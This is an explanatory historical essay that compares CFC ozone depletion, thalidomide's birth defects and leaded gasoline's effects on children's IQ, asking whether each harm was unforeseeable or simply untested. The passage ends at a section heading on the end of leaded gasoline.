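Rowland held a press conference at an American Chemical Society meeting in September 1974, and alarming news reports followed. Manufacturers replied that no one had found evidence of chlorine in the upper atmosphere. An industry committee disputed every step of the proposed pathway and pointed to volcanoes as a natural cause of ozone loss. Du Pont said repeatedly that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful. Schummer considers the argument over what would count as credible evidence partly a way to buy time. But nineteen companies helped pay for research on what happened to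 CFCs in the atmosphere.

In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that even if emissions stayed at 1973 levels, the stratosphere would eventually lose 6 to 7.5 percent of its ozone, letting 12 to 15 percent more dangerous ultraviolet light reach the ground. American consumers had already begun to avoid CFC sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them. Canada, Sweden, Denmark and Norway soon followed. At the time, no one had measured any ozone loss from CFCs. Scientists confirmed a worldwide decline only in 1988, and later analysis found that the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere had lost about 2 percent per decade between 1970 and 1991.

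Molina and Rowland at first predicted faster and longer-lasting ozone losses than scientists later measured, partly because the published rates for some reactions were inaccurate. They corrected these errors themselves. Their explanation of the gradual worldwide loss has otherwise held up well, but it gave no one reason to expect what was happening over Antarctica.

### The hole nobody predicted

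In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that ozone above a British station in Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. The seasonal loss reached 50 percent, while the National Academy of Sciences had predicted a loss of a few percent over many years.

The 1974 paper had considered only reactions between gases. Its authors noted that chlorine might also react on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere, but they left those reactions out because scientists knew almost nothing about them. Over Antarctica, the particles proved decisive. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, cuts off the air over the continent. The air becomes so cold that thin clouds of ice and frozen nitric acid form in the stratosphere. Most of the chlorine there is in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, that do not attack ozone. On the surface of the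 cloud particles, they react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The Cl₂ builds up during the dark months. When the sun returns in spring, visible light is enough to split it into chlorine atoms, which attack ozone as before. But the sun is so low that little ultraviolet light gets through, so there are few loose oxygen atoms to turn ClO back into chlorine. The chlorine comes back by another route:

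ClO + ClO → ClOOCl

ClOOCl + visible light → Cl + Cl + O₂

This version of the cycle needs no free oxygen atoms. Those atoms are scarce, and for the same reason almost no new ozone forms to replace what is lost, so the layer thins within weeks.

This surprise was unlike the one in 1974. Molina and Rowland had mentioned reactions on particles as a possibility, though they could not estimate their importance. Nobody had proposed that these reactions could cause a seasonal collapse of the ozone layer over one continent. But by 1985 scientists were measuring ozone loss for its own sake, so the British team could discover the hole without knowing what caused it, whereas nobody in 1950 had been looking for any effect of CFCs on ozone.

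NASA, the US space agency, had been measuring ozone from a satellite since 1978. Schummer writes that its scientists seem to have mistaken the low readings over Antarctica for measurement errors for several years, because the values were so far from what anyone expected. The scientists also had no routine for finding patterns in the enormous quantity of data that the satellite produced. A popular story that NASA's computers automatically deleted the low readings is probably wrong, since NASA scientists later used the satellite's data from those years to confirm the ozone hole.

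### The treaty and the recovery

In March 1985, two months before the British report appeared, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which set up a framework for joint research and later rules. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and set a binding schedule for phasing out CFCs and related compounds. Later amendments made the schedule faster and stricter, and every country eventually ratified the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the protocol, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

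Scientists still monitor the air for CFCs. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2012 and that the increase came from eastern Asia. Schummer calls this a clear violation of the Montreal Protocol. Researchers could detect the rise because they already knew which gas to measure and why it mattered.

Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since declined by about a third relative to levels before the ozone hole. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* summarizes the 2022 assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies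 continue. The executive summary of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

The size of the hole in any one year depends heavily on the weather. At its worst, the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, and WMO (2026) ranks it as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of about 9.6 million square miles (25 million square kilometers) during the peak season. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), in a release with NASA, attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex. NOAA (2026) also says that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had remained at peak levels, and that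 the ozone layer is still on course to recover later this century.

That recovery may be slower than the 2022 dates suggest. *Repair delayed* (2026), in the Indian environmental magazine *Down To Earth*, describes new research on two further threats: emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, and debris from spacecraft. Together they could delay the recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

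## Thalidomide: an injury that drug tests did not look for

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative from late 1957 until November 1961, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy*, Ruthenberg (2016) calls the birth defects that followed "a real accident and no fault" and compares them to the damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer. He condemns Grünenthal for hiding other side effects, but not for failing to foresee the birth defects. The comparison with CFCs is doubtful, because scientists knew before 1957 that a drug could deform an embryo.

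### What the maker tested

Grünenthal's scientists published their animal results on thalidomide in 1956. To test whether the drug made mice sleepy, they put eight at a time in a cage hung from a spring and recorded how much the cage shook. They counted the mice as asleep once their activity fell by half, whether or not any of them slept. They then looked for the dose that would kill half of the animals, a standard measure of the harm a drug does soon after a large dose. That dose was 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for phenobarbital and 600 for glutethimide, both older sedatives. Mice survived more than 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of thalidomide. Mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits also seemed to tolerate up to 500 milligrams per kilogram for 30 days.

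An overdose of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, could easily kill. A pill that did not kill looked like an improvement, and the company took the result as evidence that the drug was safe in general. According to The New York Review of Books, a 1958 British advertisement claimed that thalidomide had "no known toxicity" and recommended it for children.

A lethal-dose test measures only what dose kills, and for thalidomide even that result was misleading. Botting (2002), in *The History of Thalidomide*, points out that the drug barely dissolves in water and that Grünenthal never measured how much reached the animals' blood. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British distributor, Distillers, wrote in 1960 that poor absorption might explain why the drug seemed harmless. He later tested a finely ground form in sugar solution, similar to a syrup Grünenthal had begun selling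 for children, and found it highly toxic to mice.

The trials in people were also weak. One doctor gave the drug to 300 patients without a comparison group and published no figures from their blood and liver tests. Ruthenberg notes that the trials were too short to reveal slow effects and that the company needed no official permission to run them. According to Botting, nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before it went on sale.

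### An injury with a short window

*Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that thalidomide was sold in 46 countries and caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. About 5,000 of them were West German, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. Many had damage to the ears, eyes, heart, kidneys or gut. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* reports that 30 to 40 percent of affected infants died and that the drug caused an unknown number of miscarriages.

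Thalidomide caused the damage only if the mother took it between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilization, but a single 50-milligram tablet in that period was enough. Organs form in sequence, so the injury depended on which day she took it. Kim and Scialli (2011), in *Thalidomide*, give days 20 to 24 for the outer ears, 24 to 32 for the arms and 27 to 34 for the legs. Day 20 comes about a week after the first missed period, so some women would have taken the drug before they knew they were pregnant.

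Mothers who took thalidomide noticed little more than drowsiness. *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy* reports that human embryos are sensitive to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, while Grünenthal's animals had seemed to tolerate 500. If reviewers had divided the animals' dose by 100, as assessors of chemicals generally do, they would have calculated a "safe" dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram, ten times the dose to which human embryos are sensitive.

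### What scientists already knew about embryos

In 1932 the American researcher Fred Hale reported on feeding young sows a diet without vitamin A. *Vitamin A in Reproduction and Development* describes sows that ate this diet from 160 days before breeding until 30 days after. Piglets that survived to birth had poorly developed eyes or none, and some had cleft palates or misplaced kidneys. Hale concluded that a deficiency in the mother could disturb the mechanism that controls development.

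In 1941 the Australian eye doctor Norman Gregg linked cataracts and heart defects in babies to rubella infection during pregnancy. Around the same time Josef Warkany, a founder of teratology, the study of birth defects, was producing malformations in rats by controlling the mothers' diets. These experiments took a long time. *Folate Deficiency and Folic Acid Supplementation* reports that other researchers shortened them by using chemicals that block a vitamin's action, and found that blocking folic acid in pregnant rats caused many kinds of defect.

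One such chemical, aminopterin, soon had the same effect in people. *Teratogenic Genesis in Fetal Malformations* recounts that doctors used it in the 1950s to end pregnancies, and that when it failed, some of the babies were born with malformations. By the time Grünenthal launched thalidomide, researchers knew that poor nutrition, infection and at least one drug could deform a human or animal embryo while the mother survived.

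In the company's defense, aminopterin was a powerful poison that doctors gave to kill the embryo, and a chemist might reasonably have expected a mild sedative to have different effects. Evidence about more ordinary medicines became prominent only around 1960, when doctors found that hormones given to prevent miscarriage had partly masculinized some baby girls.

### Whether a test would have caught it

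Grünenthal has long maintained that its tests met the standards of the time, and thalidomide's suppliers argued that companies did not normally test drugs on pregnant animals. Botting considers the suppliers' claim false and cites Frank Berger's 1954 study of the sedative meprobamate, in which researchers fed rats the drug for 15 months, mated them in the twelfth week and examined the newborns. Ruthenberg replies that no regulator or manufacturer was asking for such tests, and that nobody would have known which experiment to do or which animal to use.

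Berger's study shows that a drug researcher had thought of the test and could perform it three years before thalidomide went on sale. But it is Botting's only example, so it does not show that such tests were common. Both sides also have a stake in a wider argument about animal experiments. Botting defends the experiments against antivivisectionists, and *The History and Implications of Testing Thalidomide on Animals* (2011) lists the value of more animal testing among the questions still in dispute.

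Whether animal tests revealed thalidomide's harm to the unborn depended largely on the species. Somers began giving the drug to pregnant rabbits in November 1961 and reported in April 1962 that their young had shortened front legs and deformed back legs. He used 150 milligrams per kilogram and later got the same result with 30. Mice did not develop the typical human defects even at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram. Reports on rats conflict, though about 20 papers from the two years after the drug's withdrawal describe smaller litters and embryos that had died in the womb.

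A company that copied Berger's rat study might therefore have seen fewer pups than usual and no deformed ones. Rats tend to eat deformed young soon after birth, and researchers can easily miss defects in such small skeletons unless they stain the bones. Tests on rabbits would probably have revealed the danger, but in 1957 they were neither required nor customary.

*Are animal models predictive for humans?* argues that even today's animal data would not have settled whether to release the drug, because almost any drug will damage the embryos of some species at some dose. This is a reasonable objection to treating animal results as predictions about people. But even a mixed result would have given the company a reason to investigate the drug's effects in pregnancy, and the company had no such result.

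The rodents in Grünenthal's original tests weren't pregnant, so their resistance to thalidomide cannot explain why the company missed the danger to fetuses. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review, nevertheless attributes the disaster to that resistance. Resistance did cause confusion later. In April 1962, Warkany still doubted that thalidomide was to blame, partly because experiments on rats had not produced similar malformations.

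### How doctors noticed

The typical limb defect, phocomelia, leaves the hands or feet close to the trunk because the long bones are missing or very short. Few doctors had ever seen a case. After delivering an affected child in 1959, a Munich gynecologist found no similar case in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children going back to 1913. In September 1960 two German doctors described babies born on consecutive days in the same small town. A clinic in Krefeld had four cases of limb deformity in the 1950s, then 13 in ten months.

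*Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) reports that 0.17 percent of newborns in Hamburg were affected, or about 1 in 600. Other malformations had not become more common. The same number of extra cases would have been much harder to notice if the drug had caused a defect that doctors already saw every week.

Finding the cause took longer. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg pediatrician, asked one family about medicines taken during the pregnancy and received a list of ten drugs that did not include thalidomide. Some combination medicines contained it without naming it on the label. Another pediatrician, Weicker, had collected 20 cases by August 1961, and five of the mothers mentioned the drug. He dismissed the connection because he had heard that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no such births, although it had never gone on sale in the United States.

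Weicker had written to American hospitals, and the only one to report cases was in Cincinnati. Richardson-Merrell, which hoped to sell thalidomide in the United States, had its drug business in Cincinnati, and a local obstetrician, Ray Nulsen, was giving the drug to pregnant women. Ruthenberg says that Nulsen delivered more than a dozen babies who were stillborn or had malformations typical of thalidomide. The report published under Nulsen's name, which Merrell's medical director wrote, concentrated on the last three months of pregnancy, when the drug no longer deforms the limbs.

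In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride delivered three babies with similar limb defects between May 4 and June 8, 1961. The hospital handled 4,000 births a year, and he had never seen phocomelia there before. Thalidomide was the only drug that all three mothers had taken. McBride persuaded the hospital to stop using the drug in June, but a professor of pharmacology thought the evidence too weak to justify the cost of an animal study.

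In November, Lenz found two more mothers who had taken the drug. He told Weicker, who rechecked his own cases and found evidence of its use in 34. Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on November 15. A newspaper published his suspicions on November 26, and the company withdrew thalidomide from the German market the next day. In a letter published in *The Lancet* in December, McBride reported multiple severe defects in almost 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with a rate of about 1.5 percent for any birth defect among babies in general. Most remaining doubts disappeared when births of affected babies stopped after the drug's withdrawal.

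### Why Frances Kelsey held back approval

Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960. Kelsey's supervisors expected no trouble with a sleeping pill, so they gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had started work the month before. At the time, a drug was approved automatically if the agency did not object within 60 days.

Kelsey objected to the quality of the evidence. She recalled in her memoir for the FDA that many of the doctors' reports were "more testimonials than scientific studies". An agency pharmacologist asked whether the animals had really absorbed the drug. Kelsey also showed the application to her husband, another pharmacologist, who picked out the claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose. "No other substance can make that claim," he wrote, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist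 saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed pain, tingling and coldness in their hands and feet after taking thalidomide for many months. These are symptoms of a kind of nerve damage called peripheral neuritis. Merrell's representative had also seen the letter but did not mention it until Kelsey asked. Grünenthal had been receiving similar reports since 1959, and one of its scientists wrote in April 1960 that the company must do everything to avoid prescription-only sales of the drug.

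The nerve damage led Kelsey to think about pregnancy. She reasoned that if a few months of treatment could injure an adult, a fetus might be exposed for as long as nine. Her FDA colleagues already worried about newborns, who cannot break down some drugs as adults can. Kelsey had also studied the malaria drug quinine during the Second World War, in experiments that included pregnant rabbits, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*.

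Merrell could offer only a study from late pregnancy. Its representative argued that any problem would already have shown up in Europe, where so many people took the drug. Problems had appeared there, but nobody had yet connected them to the drug. Kelsey did not foresee the particular injury either. "Of course we were not thinking in terms of absent arms or legs necessarily," she recalled. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) quotes a September 1961 memo in which she raised concerns about possible effects on a fetus and missing information about the nerve damage.

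Kelsey's review shows that a reviewer can stop a product for a reason other than its worst hazard. The FDA delayed approval mainly over nerve damage and weak evidence, and the delay lasted until the news arrived from Germany. Merrell was willing to put warnings about both nerve damage and pregnancy on the label, and if the company had satisfied the agency sooner, the drug could have gone on sale before then. Merrell had also given samples to more than 1,000 doctors without waiting for approval. The FDA later identified about 17 affected children in the United States, and around half of their mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

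### The mechanism, half a century later

Between 1966 and 2003, scientists proposed more than 30 explanations for the birth defects. In 2010 Takumi Ito and colleagues found that thalidomide attaches to cereblon, a protein that helps determine which other proteins a cell destroys. They gave zebrafish embryos a form of cereblon that the drug binds only weakly, and these embryos resisted the drug's effects. In 2018 researchers identified SALL4, which controls genes in the developing embryo, as one of the proteins that cells destroy when thalidomide is attached to cereblon.

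This also helps explain the confusing animal results. *Thalidomide Inhibits Human iPSC Mesendoderm Differentiation by Modulating CRBN-dependent Degradation of SALL4* reports that mice and rats have two small differences in the part of cereblon where the drug binds, and that these differences interfere with the process. No one could have chosen rabbits over rats for that reason in 1957. But companies withdrew the drug 49 years before anyone knew about cereblon's role, because doctors had found that the mothers of affected children had taken it early in pregnancy.

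### The four questions

| Harm and date | Endpoint known? | Pathway known? | Usable test? | Alarm raised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth defects, 1957 | Yes | Only in general: some drugs could injure embryos | Yes, though the choice of animal mattered | No |
| Birth defects, 1961 | Yes | Suspected for thalidomide from June | Yes | Yes, by McBride and then Lenz |
| Nerve damage, 1959–1960 | Yes | Yes, doctors suspected the drug | Yes, longer trials | Yes |

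Whether thalidomide counts as an unconceived hazard depends on how precisely someone must have described the pathway. Before 1961 nobody had suggested that this sedative would stop arms from growing, and nobody knew about cereblon. But researchers did not need either idea to mate treated animals and examine their young, and people had already asked whether other drugs could harm an embryo. Thalidomide therefore fits better among hazards that nobody tested for, although a test on the wrong species might have given false reassurance.

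### New rules and a harm they could have missed

American lawmakers had argued over drug reform for years, but after news of the thalidomide samples spread, Congress quickly and unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. The amendments required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* explains. Under the amendments and the regulations of 1963, companies also had to send the FDA safety evidence before testing a drug on people, and doctors had to obtain patients' consent. In 1966 the agency laid the foundation for standard tests covering fertility, malformations and the period around birth.

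British experts recommended similar tests on rabbits and either mice or rats. Researchers would remove some fetuses the day before birth and raise other young until weaning, then kill and examine them. Botting has no doubt that these procedures would have detected thalidomide's harm.

Animal tests that ended by weaning would have been much less useful against diethylstilbestrol (DES) than against thalidomide. Doctors had prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, since the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston studied eight young women with a vaginal cancer that was extremely rare at their age. The mothers of seven had taken DES while pregnant with them, compared with none of the mothers of 32 other young women born at about the same time. According to the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*, one patient's mother, two decades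 after taking the drug, had suggested that it might be responsible. The cancer does not appear until adolescence or adulthood, so researchers who killed every animal by weaning could not have seen it.

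## Leaded gasoline and asbestos: known dangers with unknown effects

Whether leaded gasoline and asbestos were unconceived hazards depends on the injury. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous when General Motors put it in gasoline, and a British factory inspector reported harm from asbestos dust in 1898, so neither substance ever seemed harmless, as CFCs did for forty years. But early critics did not describe lead's effect on the intelligence of children who seem well, or the cancers that appear decades after exposure to asbestos.

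### An old poison in a new fuel

Carmakers in the early 1920s wanted engines that compressed the fuel more, because such engines get more work out of each gallon. On ordinary gasoline these engines "knocked", meaning that some of the fuel burned far too fast, which made a hammering noise and could damage the motor. In December 1921 a General Motors team under Thomas Midgley, who later led the work on CFCs, found that knocking could be stopped with tetraethyl lead, a liquid whose molecules each have a lead atom attached to four small hydrocarbon groups. Two to four grams treated a gallon and cost about a penny, according to Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*. The fuel went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923 as "Ethyl" gasoline. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, notes that the word "lead" did not appear on the label.

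Tetraethyl lead is dangerous in two ways. The concentrated liquid enters the body through the skin, and its vapor through the lungs. It can reach the brain and cause insanity and death within days, but only people who make or handle it are likely to absorb that much. An engine breaks the compound down and releases the lead as fine dust, which anyone near a road may breathe. This dust poisons slowly, as lead had long poisoned painters, printers and smelter workers. The body stores much of the lead in the bones, so small daily amounts add up.

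Several scientists warned General Motors before sales began. One of them, Charles Kraus, had worked on tetraethyl lead for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service also asked whether leaded gasoline might be a serious threat to public health. Midgley replied that the company had considered the problem very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

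In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent. Some snatched at imaginary winged insects, and attendants put several in straitjackets. Five died within a week. Seven others had died over the previous year at a General Motors plant in Dayton and a DuPont plant in southern New Jersey, but almost nobody outside the companies had connected those deaths. The following spring, Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson put the death toll at the three plants at 11 to 15. Needleman gives 13 to 15, and Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19.

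Midgley met reporters on October 30, poured the liquid over his hands and blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline anyway, and the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation suspended distribution in May 1925.

### What the critics said in 1925

Two weeks later, on May 20, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming brought manufacturers, doctors and labor representatives together in Washington for a one-day conference. He told them that no federal law gave his agency power over such a product, even if it proved harmful. The transcript, the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), shows that the speakers largely agreed that careful engineering could make the factories reasonably safe, but disagreed about the risk to people outside them.

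Henderson estimated the public's dose of lead. He and a colleague had already measured carbon monoxide in city traffic, and engine tests suggested that a car burning leaded gasoline would emit about 1 milligram of lead with every 0.8 liters of carbon monoxide. Someone working in a busy street breathes 4,000 to 5,000 liters of air in ten hours. If one part in 10,000 of that air is carbon monoxide, the worker inhales almost half a liter of the gas and about half a milligram of lead. The toxicologist Rudolf Kobert had estimated that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning. Henderson admitted that some of the lead would stick in the muffler. He also pointed out that many painters and typesetters already carried about as much lead as their bodies could tolerate, so a little more could make them ill.

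Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial poisons, said that lead poisoning was slow and cumulative and usually produced no striking symptoms. She knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, even under medical supervision, and this danger would extend far beyond factories. "But how are you going to control the whole country?" she asked. She urged chemists to find something else, recalling that during the First World War Britain had replaced a toxic varnish on its warplanes after only 12 deaths.

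Joseph Aub, also of Harvard, calculated that treating all of the country's gasoline would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead a year. He was not sure this would poison anyone, but thought the company should have to prove it would not.

Defenders of leaded gasoline relied on the lack of visible victims. Detroit's health commissioner had interviewed 170 filling-station workers, most of whom had spilled the fluid or the fuel on themselves. Nine had been sick at some point in 11 months, and only one blamed the gasoline, then took it back. Health officers in 11 Ohio cities knew of no illness from it either. Henderson replied that not one good doctor in a thousand would recognize a mild case. He said ordinary physicians in Danbury, Connecticut, had failed to recognize mercury poisoning in hatters whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water.

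The conference asked for a committee of seven experts to report by January.

### Two years and 252 men

The committee had about seven months. Its investigators went to Dayton and Cincinnati, where some garages had used leaded gasoline since 1923 and still had supplies. As the US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) explains, they examined 252 men in five groups:

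- 36 drivers of cars that ran on ordinary gasoline
- 77 drivers of cars that ran on leaded gasoline
- 21 garage and filling-station workers who handled ordinary gasoline
- 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled leaded gasoline
- 61 factory workers in plants with a serious lead-dust problem

The study was carefully designed for 1925. It included the factory workers to check that its methods could detect lead poisoning. Doctors looked for symptoms, chemists measured lead in the men's feces, and laboratory staff counted red blood cells with the dark specks, or stippling, that lead can cause. To prevent bias, only the examiner who took a man's work history knew which group the man was in.

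About 12 percent of the drivers in each group had stippled cells, compared with more than 90 percent of the factory workers. Garage workers who handled leaded gasoline had absorbed somewhat more lead than those who did not, but the doctors found no clear case of poisoning among them. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel if proper rules governed its use.

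That result was weak evidence. The subjects were all adult men, typically exposed for about two years. Even for ordinary lead poisoning, finding no cases among the 134 men exposed to leaded gasoline is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent. A labor representative at the conference had counted some 767,000 chauffeurs, garage hands and others who would work in exhaust fumes all day, and 2 percent of them would be more than 15,000 people.

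The committee knew this and warned that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead led to poisoning in susceptible people or to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It urged Congress to pay for continued research under the Surgeon General, but much of the later research came instead from the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. According to the preface to one of the laboratory's follow-up reports, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation paid for the work.

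### Damage without visible poisoning

In the 1920s most doctors thought of lead poisoning as an illness that a patient either had or did not have. Its signs were severe stomach cramps, anemia, a blue line on the gums, limp wrists and, in the worst cases, convulsions. A few speakers at the 1925 conference went further. David Edsall of Harvard said that for every worker with recognizable poisoning, many more showed "ill health of an indefinite character". Haven Emerson of Columbia said that the real problem was to distinguish health from "something a little less than good health". These remarks come close to the missing idea of a harm that no examination of an individual could reveal, but Edsall and Emerson were talking about people who were at least slightly unwell, whom a good enough doctor might pick out one at a time.

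Robert Kehoe, who directed the Kettering Laboratory and was also medical director of the Ethyl company, defended the older view for forty years. He cited experiments in his laboratory in which volunteers took in lead every day and excreted almost exactly as much, so it did not seem to build up at ordinary levels. He had also never seen lead poisoning in a patient who had less than about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood when the illness began, and ordinary Americans had far less. He concluded that the body could cope with lead up to a threshold and that the public was well below it.

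A steady balance between lead intake and excretion shows that the amount of lead in the body has stopped growing, but the lead already there may still be doing damage. The threshold for lead poisoning came from patients whom doctors had diagnosed by their symptoms, so it marked the level at which symptoms appeared. Researchers who count only visible illness as harm will always find such a threshold, even if lower levels also do damage.

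Kehoe also believed that some lead in the body was natural, because he found it in everyone. In 1925 he had reported that men in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded gasoline, excreted as much lead as men who handled it. His untreated guinea pigs had also absorbed as much lead as the treated ones, and he knew this was because dust from returned cans of tetraethyl lead had contaminated the room. Edsall thought that something must have gone wrong with the human measurements too. Kehoe later found lead in a Mexican farming village as well, though Needleman points out that the villagers cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery.

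Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead isotopes to determine the age of the Earth when he found much more lead in his chemicals, in soil and in ice than theory predicted. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water to keep lead out of his samples. In 1965 he argued in a medical journal that researchers had confused "typical" levels of lead with "natural" ones. If industry had contaminated everybody, studies that compared exposed people with supposedly unexposed ones were comparing two exposed groups.

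Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from October 1965, gives Patterson's figures. An American city dweller absorbed about 20 micrograms of lead a day from food, 1 from water and 10 from the air, and a smoker absorbed another 10 from tobacco. Patterson put the natural amounts at about 1 microgram from food and almost nothing from water or air, so a typical nonsmoker absorbed about 30 times the natural amount. He estimated that the body held about 100 times as much lead as it naturally would. Lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow on a remote Californian mountain had the same mixture of isotopes, which differed from that in prehistoric sediment on the nearby ocean floor. This was good evidence that the lead in the air and snow came from industry.

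Patterson's estimates of natural lead levels were less certain, because he had no uncontaminated human body to measure and inferred them from the abundance of related metals such as calcium and barium. Later work supported him and found an even larger gap between natural and modern levels. The Oxford Lead Symposium credits him with showing that modern people carried 600 times as much lead as preindustrial people.

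Patterson had shown that the exposure was abnormal, but this did not prove that it hurt anyone. His case for harm rested partly on the narrow margin between typical blood lead levels and those at which doctors recognized poisoning. The average American had about 25 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and the threshold for poisoning was somewhere between 50 and 80, a margin few people would accept for any other poison.

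His figure for city air is also far below what Henderson had feared, even allowing for lead that people inhale but do not absorb. An honest study designed to detect the harm Henderson predicted might therefore have found leaded gasoline safe for the general public.

Kehoe and Patterson both testified before a US Senate subcommittee in 1966. Senator Edmund Muskie asked Kehoe whether doctors agreed that lead did no harm below the level that caused poisoning. "I don't think that many people would be as certain as I am," he answered. A week later Patterson told the senators that the body responds to lead along a continuum, with classical poisoning at one extreme. Needleman considers this the more scientific view, and the evidence has since confirmed it. In 1966, though, there was still little evidence of how lead affected people at levels too low to cause classical poisoning.

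### Children who never looked ill

The earliest important clue came from Boston in 1943, when Randolph Byers, a neurologist, and Elizabeth Lord, a psychologist, reported on 20 children who had been treated for lead poisoning and discharged from the hospital. Most had been poisoned by chewing painted cribs or toys. Doctors at the time believed that a child who survived lead poisoning without obvious brain damage had recovered, but 19 of the 20 were doing badly at school, and many were impulsive or could not concentrate. The study had no comparison group, and all the children had been visibly poisoned. But it was the first to describe a mental injury that persisted after a child seemed well, and it raised the question of whether lead had also harmed children whose poisoning nobody had noticed.

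That question was hard to answer because lead leaves the blood within weeks, so a blood test at school age is a poor measure of a child's exposure as a toddler. Herbert Needleman, the pediatrician who later wrote the history of Kehoe and Patterson, used baby teeth, which store lead as they grow. For a study published in 1979, he and his colleagues collected teeth from 2,335 first and second graders in two towns near Boston. They then gave detailed tests to 58 children with high lead levels in their teeth and 100 with low levels, none of whom had symptoms of lead poisoning.

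The high-lead children had an average IQ of 102.1, against 106.6 for the others, after the researchers allowed for factors such as social class and parents' intelligence. Teachers, who did not know the results, had also rated more than 2,000 of the children. The more lead a child's teeth contained, the more often the teacher described the child as distractible, disorganized or unable to follow directions.

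A gap of 4.5 IQ points is too small for a doctor to detect in one child, because a child's score can vary by several points from one day to another and nobody knows what it would have been without lead. Researchers can detect the harm only by comparing large groups, which is also where it matters most. IQ scores are scaled so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people fall within 15 points of it. If the average drops by 5 points and the spread stays the same, the share of people below 70, a common cutoff for intellectual disability, rises from 2.3 to 4.8 percent. The number of disabled children roughly doubles, but no single case can be traced to lead.

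Critics disputed how Needleman had selected and analyzed his sample. Investigations found errors but no fraud, and his main result survived reanalysis. A more basic weakness is that the study examined the children only once, at school age, so it could not rule out that children with learning difficulties swallowed more dust and paint. Other researchers therefore began to follow children from birth or infancy, measuring the lead in their blood several times before testing them.

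In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven such studies from the United States, Mexico, Australia and what was then Yugoslavia, with 1,333 children in all. They adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight and the quality of the home. The relationship they found is approximately:

IQ points lost = 2.7 × ln(new blood lead ÷ old blood lead)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and blood lead is in micrograms per deciliter (a tenth of a liter). What counts is the ratio between the two levels, so the earliest increases do the most damage per microgram:

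| Rise in blood lead (micrograms per deciliter) | Estimated loss of IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 |

Kehoe's threshold would predict nearly the reverse. More than half of the loss between 2.4 and 30 occurs below 10, at levels that doctors in the 1960s would have considered exceptionally good. The formula cannot hold at zero, where it would give an infinite loss, and the pooled studies included few children with very low levels. But it fits the available data better than a straight line does, and none of the analyses found a safe level.

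### The end of leaded gasoline

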